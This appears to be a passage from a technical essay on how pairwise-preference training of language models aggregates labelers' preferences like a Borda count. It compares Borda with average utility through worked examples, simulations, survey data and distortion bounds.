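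For example, when β = 0.05 in the three-option profile, the formula predicts that a leads b by 0.0400 in Borda score and that b leads c by 0.0100. The exact leads are 0.0394 and 0.0099.

The approximation gets worse as β times the utility difference grows:

| β × utility difference | Straight-line estimate | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
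| 4 | 1.50 | 0.98 |

At a value of 4, the estimate is above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The actual probability is already close to 1, so someone who cares twice as much counts for hardly any more.

The cubic term gives a condition that guarantees the two criteria put a pair of options in the same order. If $M$ is the largest utility difference that anyone sees between two options, then $x$ has a higher Borda score than $y$ whenever its lead in average utility is more than $\beta^2M^3/6$. In the three-option profile, $M$ is 8 and a leads b by 3.2 in average utility, so the condition holds for β up to 0.19. The condition is stricter than necessary, since b overtakes a in Borda score only when β is between 2.2 and 2.3. At β = 1, a still leads in Borda score, but by 0.08 instead of the predicted 0.8.

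Very noisy answers contain little information, so it takes about 10,000 comparisons before the gap between a win rate of 51% and one of 50% is twice the standard error. The result also requires everyone to have the same sharpness. If person $i$ has sharpness $\beta_i$, the Borda scores follow the average of $\beta_i u_i(x)$, so careful labelers get more weight.

Small differences are plausible when labelers compare two similar answers to an easy question. They are much less plausible when one response could seriously harm somebody, and failing to account for strong preferences would do the most damage in those cases.

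### The best guess from rankings alone

Suppose instead that we know everyone's complete ranking, without noise, but not how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Many utilities fit the same rankings, so no rule can always find the option with the highest average utility. But if we have some idea of how utilities are distributed, we can look for the rule that does best on average over that distribution.

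Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, models each voter's utility for each option as an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A voting system's effectiveness is its gain in total utility over a random choice, as a percentage of the gain from always choosing the option with the highest total utility. The GitHub user endolith, in *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*, transcribed the formulas for effectiveness with $m$ options and many voters, which are $\sqrt{m/(m+1)}$ for Borda and $\sqrt{3m}/(m+1)$ for plurality. With three options, Borda is 86.6% effective and plurality 75%. With ten, the figures are 95.3% and 49.8%.

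Borda improves as options are added because an option's rank becomes a better estimate of its utility. If someone ranks a hundred options whose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the one in 30th place has a utility of about 0.7. A Borda score is an average percentile, so if everyone's utilities filled the same range evenly, it would nearly match average utility. The two criteria would then agree on almost any profile, even if people's tastes were correlated. Such an even spread is unlikely if most responses to a prompt are mediocre and a few are very good or very bad.

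Weber also found a system that beats Borda with three options, at 87.5%. Each voter votes either for one option or against one. This does not contradict the case for Borda, because the ballot contains information that a ranking doesn't. Voters choose between the two kinds of vote based on whether their middle option is better or worse than their average for the three options.

The best rule also depends on how success is measured. *On the Justice of Voting Systems* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, 2006) uses Weber's uniform utilities but measures how often a rule finds the best option. With two voters and three options, Borda does so about 74% of the time. Rules that give second place less than half the value of first place do better, but by less than half a percentage point.

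The difference comes from voters with opposite rankings, such as x, y, z and z, y, x. Borda produces a three-way tie, and all three options have the same expected total utility. But the shared second choice y has the highest total only 30% of the time, so a rule that avoids y picks the option with the highest total slightly more often. This doesn't increase expected utility, because y is also less likely than x or z to have the lowest total.

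### Scoring each place by its expected utility

In 2012, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, found the rule that maximises expected average utility for a much wider class of distributions. They assume that people's utilities are independent draws from one distribution, and that this distribution is neutral, meaning that it stays the same if we rename the options. One person's utilities for different options can still be correlated. The best rule is then a positional scoring rule, and the score for each place is the expected utility of the option that a person puts there:

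$$s_k = \mathbb{E}[\,u_i(x) \mid i \text{ ranks } x \text{ in place } k\,].$$

*Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose we know a person's utilities in descending order but not which option has which utility. Because the distribution is neutral, every assignment of options to these utilities is equally likely. The person's ranking therefore shows which option goes with each place in the order, but gives no information about how large the utilities are. So our best estimate of the person's utility for their k-th choice is always $s_k$. Because people's utilities are independent, we can average these estimates to get each option's expected average utility, and the result is exact for any number of people.

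If a person's utilities for three options are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, they divide the interval into four parts of equal expected length. The expected utilities of the person's first, second and third choices are therefore 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These are equally spaced, so they give the same ranking as Borda points of 2, 1 and 0. The same argument gives equal spacing for any number of options.

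The points of 3, 1 and 0 mentioned earlier for exponential utilities come from the same formula. If the mean is 1, the expected value of the lowest of three draws is 1/3, the next is 1/2 higher, and the highest is 1 above that. The scores are 11/6, 5/6 and 1/3. Subtracting 1/3 and doubling gives 3, 1 and 0, so second place is worth only a third as much as first.

In the three-option profile, a wins under the exponential scores and b wins under Borda. To find where the winner changes, let first place be worth 1, second place $s$, and last place 0. Option a averages 0.6 and option b averages $0.3 + 0.7s$, so b wins if $s$ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. This threshold lies between the values of $s$ under the exponential scores (1/3) and Borda (1/2).

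With three options, independent utilities drawn from any symmetric distribution have equal expected gaps between ranks, so Borda is optimal for normal utilities as well as uniform ones. With more options, symmetry no longer guarantees equal gaps. For ten normally distributed utilities, the expected gap between first and second place is more than twice the gap between fifth and sixth.

How much does the wrong spacing cost? We can apply Weber's measure to exponential utilities as well:

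| Options | Plurality, uniform utilities | Borda, uniform utilities | Borda, exponential utilities | Best scores, exponential utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 87% | 75% | 76% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% | 83% | 89% |
| 20 | 37% | 98% | 85% | 93% |

For exponential utilities, Borda's equal spacing loses very little with three options. With twenty, it loses about 8 percentage points, and as the number of options grows, Borda levels off near 87% while the best scores approach 100%. So Weber's conclusion that Borda is almost perfect with many options does not hold if a few responses are far better than the rest. A developer who has only pooled comparisons cannot switch to the better scores, because Borda is the only positional scoring rule that can be computed from those comparisons.

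The best scores depend on how utilities are combined as well as how they are distributed. Armstrong and Mattei extend the result to other ways of combining utilities, including the Nash product. For the Nash product, the best scores in a large population are the expected logarithms of the utilities. With three options and uniform utilities, these rescale to 1, 2/3 and 0, which favours widely acceptable second choices more than Borda does. Borda's equal spacing therefore suits average utility in particular when utilities are uniform, and is not a neutral default.

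### Why a good average is no guarantee

The expected scores average over all the utilities that could have produced a set of rankings, but the actual population has only one set of utilities. In the three-option profile, lowering the majority's utility for a from 10 to 3.5 changes the utilitarian choice but not the rankings, so any rule that uses only rankings must miss the utilitarian choice in at least one of the two cases.

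Knowing the typical utility of each place would help in this profile. People's average utilities for their first, second and last choices are 7.1, 2.5 and 1.2, so second place is worth only 22% as much as first on a scale where last place is 0 and first is 1, and a wins if places are scored by these averages. Such knowledge is not always enough, because with two options every sensible scoring rule reduces to majority rule, which would reject the Pell Grant information in the example above. Even in Weber's model, where majority rule is the best rule for two options, it picks the option with the higher total utility only about 80% of the time when there are many voters.

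These results also do not rule out bad worst cases. Alipour and Goyal (2026) note in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that Borda's distortion is unbounded when voters report noiseless rankings.

The assumptions behind the average are demanding too. If people are independent and the distribution is neutral, each person is equally likely to have any ranking, which Boutilier and colleagues call unrealistic. Among 100 people with three options, we would expect about 17 to have each of the six rankings, so a profile in which 60 people share one is practically impossible. Anyone who observed the three-option profile in a large population would have good reason to reject the model that makes Borda optimal.

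In such a model, individual differences average out in a large population, so all options approach the same average utility and the choice between them matters little. In real populations, some options are usually better than others by a margin that does not shrink as more people join. *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) shows that a large population can then make the problem easier. If we observe each person's utility plus an independent error that averages zero, the errors cancel, and the Borda rule often finds the best option or one close to it. Rules that always choose the Condorcet winner can do the same.

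However, the errors have to average zero for every option. In the three-option profile, the rankings understate a's lead for everyone who likes it best, and b would still be the Borda winner if a million more people with the same mix of preferences were added. More labelers can remove random error in judging how much people care, but not an error that always favours the same option.

### What simulations found

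For each of several profile sizes, Boutilier and colleagues generated 1,000 random profiles with uniform utilities and compared the total utility of the best option with that of the Borda winner. With 100 voters, the best option's total was 0.69% higher on average with three options and 0.27% higher with twenty. The difference did not exceed 10% in any profile.

These small losses make Borda look better than it is. With 100 independent voters, every option has an average utility close to 0.5, so even a random choice would lose only about 5% with three options and 11% with twenty. Borda achieves roughly 86% of the possible gain over a random choice with three options and 98% with twenty, which is close to what Weber's formula predicts.

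A second experiment used the Jester dataset, in which people rated jokes on a continuous scale from −10 to 10. Boutilier and colleagues took the eight most-rated jokes and the 50,699 people who had rated all of them, shifted the ratings to a 0–20 scale, and treated them as utilities. They learned a scoring rule from 100 groups of 100 people and tested it on 406 other groups. The learned rule gave many more points to first place than to second and far fewer to last place than to seventh, with small steps in between. Its average loss was 0.86%, compared with 0.61% for Borda and 1.13% for a rule that gives one point to each person's top three jokes. Boutilier and colleagues attribute the learned rule's slightly worse performance than Borda to overfitting.

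This is encouraging for Borda because the ratings did not come from an artificial distribution. But a common rating scale limits how strongly anyone can express a preference, and nobody rating jokes has as much at stake as the student who badly needs the Pell Grant. The percentages also depend on where the scale starts, since adding the same amount to every rating makes the same loss a smaller percentage.

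Correlated preferences are a harder test, because the theorem about expected scores assumes that people's preferences are independent. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, simulated voters and candidates as points in a space, varying the number of dimensions and how widely the candidates were spread relative to the voters. Borda performed well and plurality poorly.

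Armstrong and Mattei ran larger simulations with 100 voters and 20 options. They searched for the best scoring rule on 20,000 profiles and tested it on another 20,000. For some profiles, they drew utilities independently from distributions such as the uniform and the exponential. For others, they gave voters and options random positions in a space, and a voter's utility for an option decreased as the distance between them increased.

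No standard rule did well in every setting. This finding covers targets from the worst-off voter's utility to the best-off voter's, so it is weaker evidence against Borda for someone who cares only about average utility. In most of the spatial settings, the best scores differed clearly from the expected utility of each place, which confirms that the theorem's formula can fail when voters are not independent. But when the positions were distributed uniformly in a cube, Borda came very close to the best rule the search found. Armstrong and Mattei suggest that Borda may be exactly optimal there but have not proved it.

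## When the two criteria give different orderings

The Borda and utilitarian orderings differ when the number of comparisons an option wins doesn't reflect how much people gain from it. A minority may have far more at stake than the majority, or a compromise may win many comparisons by small margins. A single step in a ranking can also represent a large or tiny difference in utility. Borda scores also depend on which options labelers compare, which doesn't affect average utility. Average utility gives the better answer in some of these cases, and reasonable people will disagree about others.

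### An intense minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its college-advice chatbot on the preferences of its customers, most of whom are well-off. The training makes the chatbot mention the Pell Grant less often, so some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

Suppose the grant information is worth 1 unit less than the other content to 80% of students and 10 units more to the other 20%. Its average utility is then 1.2 units higher. But if the comparisons have no noise, it wins only 20% of them, so its Borda score is 0.35, against 0.65 for the other content.

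Part of the problem is that the company's customers are unusually rich. A more representative sample would contain more low-income students, but Borda would favour the grant information only if they made up over half of the sample. Average utility favours it if they make up more than one in eleven. So better sampling would often not be enough to make Borda favour the grant information.

Noise in the students' choices helps the minority a little. At β = 1, well-off students choose the other content only 73% of the time, so the grant information wins 42% of comparisons instead of 20%. Raising the low-income students' gain from 10 to 1,000 would barely change this, because they already choose the grant information nearly every time. The grant information wins more than half of comparisons only if β is below about 0.5, where well-off students choose the content they prefer at most 62% of the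 time.

Suppose the chatbot could also mention the grant in a single sentence, which would lower utility by only 0.1 units for the 80% and raise it by 9 for the 20%.

| Response | Average gain | Borda score without noise | Borda score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 0 | **0.70** | 0.50 |
| One sentence | **1.72** | 0.50 | **0.57** |
| Full explanation | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

A single sentence about the grant has the highest average utility. With noisy answers it also has the highest Borda score, because well-off students hardly care about one sentence and choose almost at random. Without noise, they always reject it because it lowers their utility by 0.1, so the chatbot doesn't mention the grant. A developer who selects labelers for their consistency could therefore make the result worse.

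Average utility seems clearly right here. A well-off student can skip a paragraph, while a poorer one may miss out on the money for a degree, and we can judge the value of that money without relying on how strongly anyone says they want it. But average utility would also favour a response that 20% of users love because it flatters their prejudices. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against catering to extreme preferences because of this kind of danger. Someone who doubts that developers can distinguish need from strong feeling may prefer a rule that limits each user's influence.

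Shirali and colleagues describe a case in which the minority is harmed instead of missing a benefit. In their example, 90% of people value one response at 1 and the other at 0.5, but the remaining 10% find the first response offensive and value it at −10. The offensive response has an average utility of −0.1, yet at β = 1 its Borda score is 0.53, higher than the inoffensive response's 0.47.

Halpern and colleagues give a common description of the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. This is true only if strong objections lead to low ranks. With only two responses, someone offended by a response and someone mildly annoyed by it both rank it second. If everyone else ranked the inoffensive response directly below the offensive one, the offended 10% in this example could prevail, even without noise, only by ranking at least nine other responses between the two.

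### A compromise that nobody values much

With more than two options, Borda can also favour an option in the middle. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of people who want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average utility** | **4/3** | 1 | **4/3** |
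| Borda score without noise | 0.44 | **0.61** | 0.44 |
| Borda score at β = 1 | 0.499 | **0.502** | 0.499 |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average utility, and medium ones come last. The Borda rule reverses this order, a result that Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion".

The size of the reversal depends on noise. Type A loses 3 units by getting a medium summary instead of a long one, while types B and C gain 1 unit each. Without noise, medium wins by two votes to one. At β = 1, type A chooses long 95% of the time, while types B and C choose medium only 73% of the time. Type A's stronger preference then almost cancels the other two, and medium wins just 50.3% of comparisons. The gap between this win rate and 50% would reach twice the standard error only after about 100,000 comparisons. If β is below about 0.96, short and long summaries rank above medium.

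The difference in margins also matters for the trained policy. Suppose that the reference policy produces the three lengths equally often and that λ = 0.1. The reward gap from noise-free answers is ln 2, so the trained model would write medium summaries 99.8% of the time. With answers at β = 1, the gap is about 0.013, and the model would write medium summaries 36% of the time. If we used average utilities as the rewards, it would write them about 2% of the time. So even where noise makes Borda's reversal look negligible, the policy is still far from the utilitarian one.

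A short or a long summary might give a third of readers 4 units of utility and the rest nothing, while a medium one gives every reader 1. Many people would choose the medium summary, accepting a quarter less average utility to avoid leaving two thirds of readers with nothing. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point with two responses, one worth 2 to everyone and the other worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first has the higher Nash product.

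The argument from fairness is weaker if the same people use the model repeatedly. A policy that alternates between short and long summaries gives types A and B an average of 2 units, twice what they get from medium summaries, and only type C does worse. The average across everyone is still 4/3. Alternating would nevertheless seem unfair to someone who thinks type C should get something.

Borda is an unreliable way to protect people from bad results. If a medium summary were worth 0.01 to everyone instead of 1, nobody's ranking would change, and the noise-free Borda score would still be 0.61. We would then give up nearly all of the average utility for a benefit nobody would notice. Someone who chooses the medium summary because it gives everyone something reasonable has to know that it is reasonable, and rankings do not contain that information.

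Shirali and colleagues found the same tendency when they trained DPO on artificial data. The prompts and responses were numbers from 1 to 40 arranged in a circle. Three equally common types had their favourite responses 10 steps below the prompt, at the prompt, and 10 steps above it. Their utilities fell off differently with distance, so average utility was highest about 10 steps from the prompt on either side. The utilitarian policy favoured those responses, but DPO favoured responses near the prompt, largely in line with the Borda scores.

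Halpern and colleagues mention the older criticism that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones that people love or hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, links this tendency to language models and suggests that some can feel like "the safe average" partly because of the loss function, and not only because of deliberate safety training. The summary example supports this as a possible mechanism. But a policy can also become bland if labeling instructions reward caution or if training concentrates it on a few responses, so blandness alone is weak evidence of Borda aggregation.

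### Large and small steps in a ranking

Some of these disagreements disappear if we rescale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, as relative utilitarianism does. In the grant example with two responses, the rescaled averages are 0.8 for the other content and 0.2 for the grant information. In the summary example, they are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.33, because type C's one-unit preference for medium now counts as much as type A's four-unit preference for long. Both results match Borda's. So in these two cases, the original orderings differ because average utility, unlike Borda, gives more influence to people with more at stake.

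The three-option profile is different:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled utility for 60% of people | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Rescaled utility for 30% of people | 0 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Rescaled utility for 10% of people | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0.600** | 0.425 | 0.300 |
| Average if every second choice is worth 0.5 | 0.600 | **0.650** | 0.250 |

Option a still has the highest average, so differences in scale don't fully explain the disagreement with Borda. In the last row, each person's second choice is given a utility of 0.5, which produces the Borda ordering. This raises b's average by 0.225, entirely because of the 60% of people who rank b second but value it only slightly more than c. The rescaled averages would agree with Borda only if these people valued b at more than 5.33 on the original scale, instead of 3.

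In every pair of options in this profile, the majority prefers the one with the higher average utility, so an intense minority does not explain the different orderings either. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the profile to prove that a fitted reward model can depart from average utility even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair.

Option a therefore seems better, since it wins by average utility, rescaled utility and majority vote. The best argument for b is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank a last. Someone who wants to avoid people's worst outcomes might accept a lower average for that reason. But if they care about how well the worst-off person does, they should choose c, which gives everyone 2 units.

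Borda is not always wrong when it rejects a majority's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins with 7 Borda points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five like blue best. The paper calls this result counterintuitive. If each person's utilities run from 0 for their worst colour to 1 for their best, blue has an average utility of 0.6, and red has a higher one if the three people who prefer blue value red at more than 1/3. If they like red nearly as much as blue, they lose little when red is chosen, and the other two avoid their worst colour. If they find red nearly as bad as green, blue has the higher average utility and they are right to object to Borda's choice.

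### The choice of comparisons

The Borda ordering can also change without any change in preferences, if the share of comparisons that include each response changes. In the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of person values responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ at 6, 1 and 4, and a second, equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. Raising the share of $y_3$ in the comparisons from 2% to 4% moves $y_1$ above $y_2$ in Borda score.

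We can find the point at which the order changes. At β = 1, the pooled win rates are:

- $y_2$ against $y_1$: 50.2%
- $y_1$ against $y_3$: 57.5%
- $y_2$ against $y_3$: 52.0%

Let $q$ be the probability of drawing $y_3$ as an opponent, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ share the rest equally. Then

$$B(y_2) - B(y_1) \approx 0.0021\,(1-q) - 0.0545\,q,$$

which is zero when $q$ is about 3.7%. The first term is the advantage of $y_2$ in direct comparisons, and the second is its disadvantage against $y_3$.

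The logistic curve causes this disadvantage, even though $y_2$ exceeds $y_3$ by 1 unit on average and $y_1$ exceeds it by only 0.5. For the two types, $y_2$ is respectively 3 units worse and 5 units better than $y_3$, so its win rates are 5% and 99%. Both rates are close to their limits, so the larger gain barely outweighs the smaller loss. For $y_1$, the differences are 2 units better and 1 unit worse, and the win rates are 88% and 27%.

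The two Borda scores differ by only about 0.001 when $q$ is 2% and by less than 0.0002 when it is 4%, so the change between 2% and 4% is from one near-tie to another. With uniform comparisons, however, $y_1$ leads by 0.017. The order is also sensitive to noise. Shirali and colleagues report that halving β to 0.5 puts $y_2$ ahead again under uniform comparisons. If there is no noise, the two types have exactly opposite rankings and all three responses tie, whatever the comparison distribution.

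A slightly different third response produces a larger reversal. Suppose $y_3$ is worth 2 to both types, so that nobody likes it best and its average utility is far below that of the other two. $y_2$ has the higher Borda score until $y_3$ is added. With uniform comparisons, $y_1$ then leads by 0.62 to 0.55, so the Borda rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives here. With much noisier answers, at β = 0.25, $y_2$ keeps its lead. Without noise, $y_1$ and $y_2$ tie until $y_3$ is added, and $y_1$ then leads by 0.67 to 0.50. Adding $y_3$ helps $y_1$ because the first type ranks $y_3$ between the other two and the second type ranks it last. Counting places therefore makes the first type's preference between $y_1$ and $y_2$ look stronger, although the second type's is stronger, by 6 units to 5.

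Uneven sampling also makes Borda scores harder to estimate. Gölz and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimated scores, and this bound grows as the least-sampled option gets rarer. Once that option is rare enough, halving its share roughly doubles the bound unless developers collect more data.

In this example, the average utilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are fairly close, at 4.5 and 5, so choosing the wrong one would not be a serious mistake. The objection to Borda is that a developer can unintentionally change the result by changing how they sample responses. A possible defence is that opponents can come from a distribution that matters for its own sake. If the opponents are the current model's typical responses, the Borda score measures how often people would prefer a new response to what they get now, which is a sensible basis for deciding whether to replace the model. However, it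 doesn't measure how much people would gain, and it can change every time the model does.

### Survey answers about electric vehicles

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effects in real survey data from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. In their main example, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. The possible answers were A (very likely), B (somewhat likely), C (not too likely) and D (not at all likely). Of the respondents, 45% were Republicans, 48% were Democrats, and 7% leaned to neither party or refused to say. Shirali and colleagues treated each group as a type with its own utility function.

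The participants did not compare pairs of answers or report utilities. Shirali and colleagues inferred each group's utilities from how often its members gave each answer, using the Luce-Shepard model:

$$P(\text{answer } i) = \frac{e^{u(i)}}{\sum_j e^{u(j)}}.$$

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Under the model, an answer's utility is the logarithm of its share within the group, plus a constant that does not affect the ordering. From these utilities, Shirali and colleagues calculated each answer's average utility over the population and the win probabilities used in the Borda rule.

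Average utility ranked D first. D was the top answer among Republicans and second among those with no party. Borda with uniform comparisons ranked C first, although C was only second or third in each group. Shirali and colleagues then changed the comparison distribution by a total variation distance of 0.2, which means moving a fifth of the draws from some answers to others. This changed which answer had the highest Borda score, but not the average utilities.

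It is hard to say that either answer is better, because the question is about what each person expects to buy, not which answer they would like a whole country to give. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked about electric vehicles again, 48% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans said they would seriously consider one. If a language model had to answer as one typical American, C might be a good choice because it is at most two steps from anyone's answer. Someone who wanted the model to express a view that a large group really holds might choose D.

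The inferred utilities are also doubtful. A person who answers "not at all likely" would presumably find "not too likely" a better description of themselves than "very likely", but the model does not use the order of the answers. It calculates the choice between C and A only from how many people in the group gave each. Because the model uses logarithms, a fall in an answer's share from 40% to 20% lowers its utility by 0.69, and so does a fall from 2% to 1%. An answer that a group almost never gives therefore gets a very low utility for that group, whether its members hate the answer or it does not apply to them.

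Shirali and colleagues report a few other examples where the two orderings differ, including questions about Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, but say that the orderings agree for most questions. They suggest that this is because the groups often answered similarly. The electric-vehicle question therefore illustrates that the orderings can differ, but does not show how often they do.

Shirali and colleagues also found that some change in the comparison distribution could alter the Borda ordering in 306 (20%) of 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of the cases where the ordering could change, a shift of less than 0.23 in total variation distance was enough. They call this a modest change, but with four answers, a shift of 0.23 could nearly remove one answer from the comparisons or nearly double its share. Such a change could easily happen by accident when a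 language model generates the responses, because some responses are far more likely than others.

Dividing respondents by party probably makes both kinds of problem look rarer than they are, because the analysis treats disagreement among Republicans, or among Democrats, as noise around that party's shared utility function. If Shirali and colleagues had put all the respondents into a single group, the two orderings would have agreed on every question, and changing the comparison distribution could not have altered either one.

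## How much average utility a Borda ordering can lose

Without noise, the Borda rule picks option b in the three-option profile. Option b has an average utility of 2.8, while option a has 6, so the ratio of the best average to the one achieved is about 2.1. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all the populations it might face. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

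A ratio only makes sense if the utilities have a meaningful zero. If we add 100 to every utility in the profile, nobody's preferences change, but the ratio falls from 2.1 to 1.03. Work on distortion therefore assumes that utilities are never negative, and that zero means an option is worthless to the person rating it.

Utilities also need a limit, because otherwise one person with enormous utilities could make almost any method look arbitrarily bad. One convention, called unit-sum, is that each person's utilities add up to one. Another is that every utility lies between 0 and 1. The second allows people to have different amounts at stake, but without noise it is too weak to give any guarantee. Suppose 60% of people prefer x to y, 40% prefer y to x, and everyone values their less preferred option at 0. If the majority values x at 0.001 and the minority values y at 1, choosing x loses a factor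 of 667 in average utility. With the same rankings but the intensities reversed, choosing y is at least as bad a mistake.

### Rankings without noise

The Borda rule has unbounded distortion even when each person's utilities sum to one and people report their rankings without noise. Suppose there are ten options and nine equally large groups of people, each with a different favourite. Everyone ranks the tenth option, s, second. Then s gets eight points from each person, while the nine favourites get about four on average, so the Borda rule picks s.

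These rankings fit very different utilities:

| What people care about | Average utility of s | Average utility of each favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Only their favourite, worth almost 1 | almost 0 | 0.11 |
| Their favourite and s, worth about 0.5 each | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The alternative s is nearly worthless in the first row and an excellent compromise in the second. The ratio grows without limit as the utility of s in the first row approaches zero.

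A rule that avoids s has to pick somebody's favourite. But the group that likes this option best may value all ten options almost equally, at about 0.1 each, while everyone else values their own favourite and s at about 0.5 each. The chosen option then has an average utility of 0.011 and s has 0.456, 41 times as much. So no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 41 for these rankings. With $m$ options, the same construction gives a ratio of $m(m-2)/2+1$, which grows with the square of $m$.

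Plurality achieves this order. Its winner is the first choice of at least $1/m$ of people, and under unit-sum a first choice is worth at least $1/m$. The winner's average utility is therefore at least $1/m^2$, and no option can average more than 1. Alipour and Goyal see a tension here, because plurality ignores most of each ranking and suffers from vote splitting, yet its guarantee is the best of any deterministic rule, up to a constant factor. The guarantee is this good because the unit-sum assumption ensures some utility for each person's first choice but not for any other option.

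A rule that chooses at random can have a better guarantee, but the guarantee still weakens as the number of options $m$ grows. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every randomised rule has a distortion of at least order $\sqrt{m}$ for some set of rankings, and they construct a rule that comes close to this bound. A language model has so many possible responses that neither $m^2$ nor $\sqrt{m}$ is a useful guarantee.

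### What noise reveals

Win rates do contain some information about intensity if people answer by the Bradley-Terry model, each with their own utilities between 0 and 1. This is true even if each person answers only once, because weak preferences produce choices close to 50:50.

The logistic curve distorts this information because it is not straight, but Gölz and colleagues bound the distortion by showing that the curve lies between two straight lines. Let $t$ be a utility difference between 0 and 1. The curve $\sigma(\beta t)$ starts at one half with a slope of $\beta/4$ and then flattens, so it lies below its tangent at $t=0$ and above the line joining its values at $t=0$ and $t=1$, which has a slope of $\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12$. At β = 5, the two slopes are 1.25 and 0.49.

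For one person who prefers x to y, the tangent limits how far the probability of choosing x can rise above one half. For one who prefers y, the other line shows how far it must fall below. Because utilities are never negative, a single inequality covers both cases, and averaging it over people gives

$$p(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\text{AvgUtil}(x) - \big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,\text{AvgUtil}(y).$$

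If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left side is not negative. The average utility of y can then be at most $K$ times that of x, where $K$ is the ratio of the two slopes:

$$K = \frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

$K$ is close to 1 when β is small, because the relevant part of the curve is then almost straight. It is 2.53 at β = 5 and approaches β/2 as β grows. With only two options, following the majority loses at most a factor of $K$ in average utility.

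With many options, no method can guarantee a smaller loss than this from one comparison per person, however many people take part. At β = 5, suppose about 2.5% of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses a. The second group chooses almost at random, but it is large enough that its slight preference against a balances the first group's votes, and every pair splits 50:50. The average utility of a is 0.0247, and that of every other option is 0.0098. The data would look the same if a different option took the place of a, so no method can reliably identify the option with the highest average utility.

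The argument relies on each person answering only once, because the pattern of one person's answers could reveal *a*. Gölz and colleagues extend the bound to several answers per person for any rule, including the Borda rule, that almost never picks an option that loses to every other option in a majority vote.

### Maximal lotteries

One method, called maximal lotteries, achieves the lower bound exactly. It is based on a two-player game in which each player names an option, and the player whose option has the higher win rate receives the difference between the two win rates. The method finds the best strategy, which may involve randomising, and uses it to choose an option.

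If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty, so it picks option a in the three-option profile. If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, the lottery gives each option a one-third chance.

The game is symmetric between the two players, so the best strategy cannot lose on average to any other. A maximal lottery therefore wins at least half of its comparisons against the option with the highest average utility. Applying the straight-line inequality once gives a distortion of at most $K$.

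### The bounds for Borda

The Borda rule has a weaker guarantee because the winner may owe its place to comparisons with other options, and may never have to beat the option with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which curvature does damage in two places. The following table gives a version of it at β = 5:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 2.5% of people | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
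| Utility for 1.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Utility for 95.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| **Average utility** | **0.034** | 0.025 | 0.010 |

Options a and b split their comparisons evenly, and so do b and c, although a has higher average utility than b, and b much higher than c. A tiny increase in the utility of c lets it beat b. If nearly all comparisons are against b, c then has the highest Borda score, and the rule loses a factor of 3.5 in average utility. Slightly more people prefer a to c than c to a, but the data contain too few comparisons between those two to affect the result. A maximal lottery would never choose c, because c loses to a.

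As β grows, this construction makes Borda's distortion at least about β. Gölz and colleagues also proved an upper bound of $K^2$, which is of order β². Their proof uses the straight-line inequality twice, first to show that the Borda winner cannot be much worse than a typical opponent, and then to compare it with the best option.

Alipour and Goyal lowered the upper bound to

$$2K = \beta\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

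If the Borda winner wins at least half of its comparisons with the best option, the loss is at most $K$. Otherwise, the proof depends on how good the other options are. If they have at least half the average utility of the best option, the Borda winner is within a factor of $K$ of them, because it wins at least half of its comparisons with them, and so it is within a factor of $2K$ of the best option. If they have less than half, the best option must beat them so often that the Borda winner needs substantial utility to match the best option's Borda score, which again limits the loss to $2K$.

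The new bound is an improvement only when β is above about 3.8, since $K^2$ is smaller than $2K$ when $K$ is below 2. Taking the lower of the two gives these guarantees:

| β | Maximal lotteries | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 17.67 | 20.00 |

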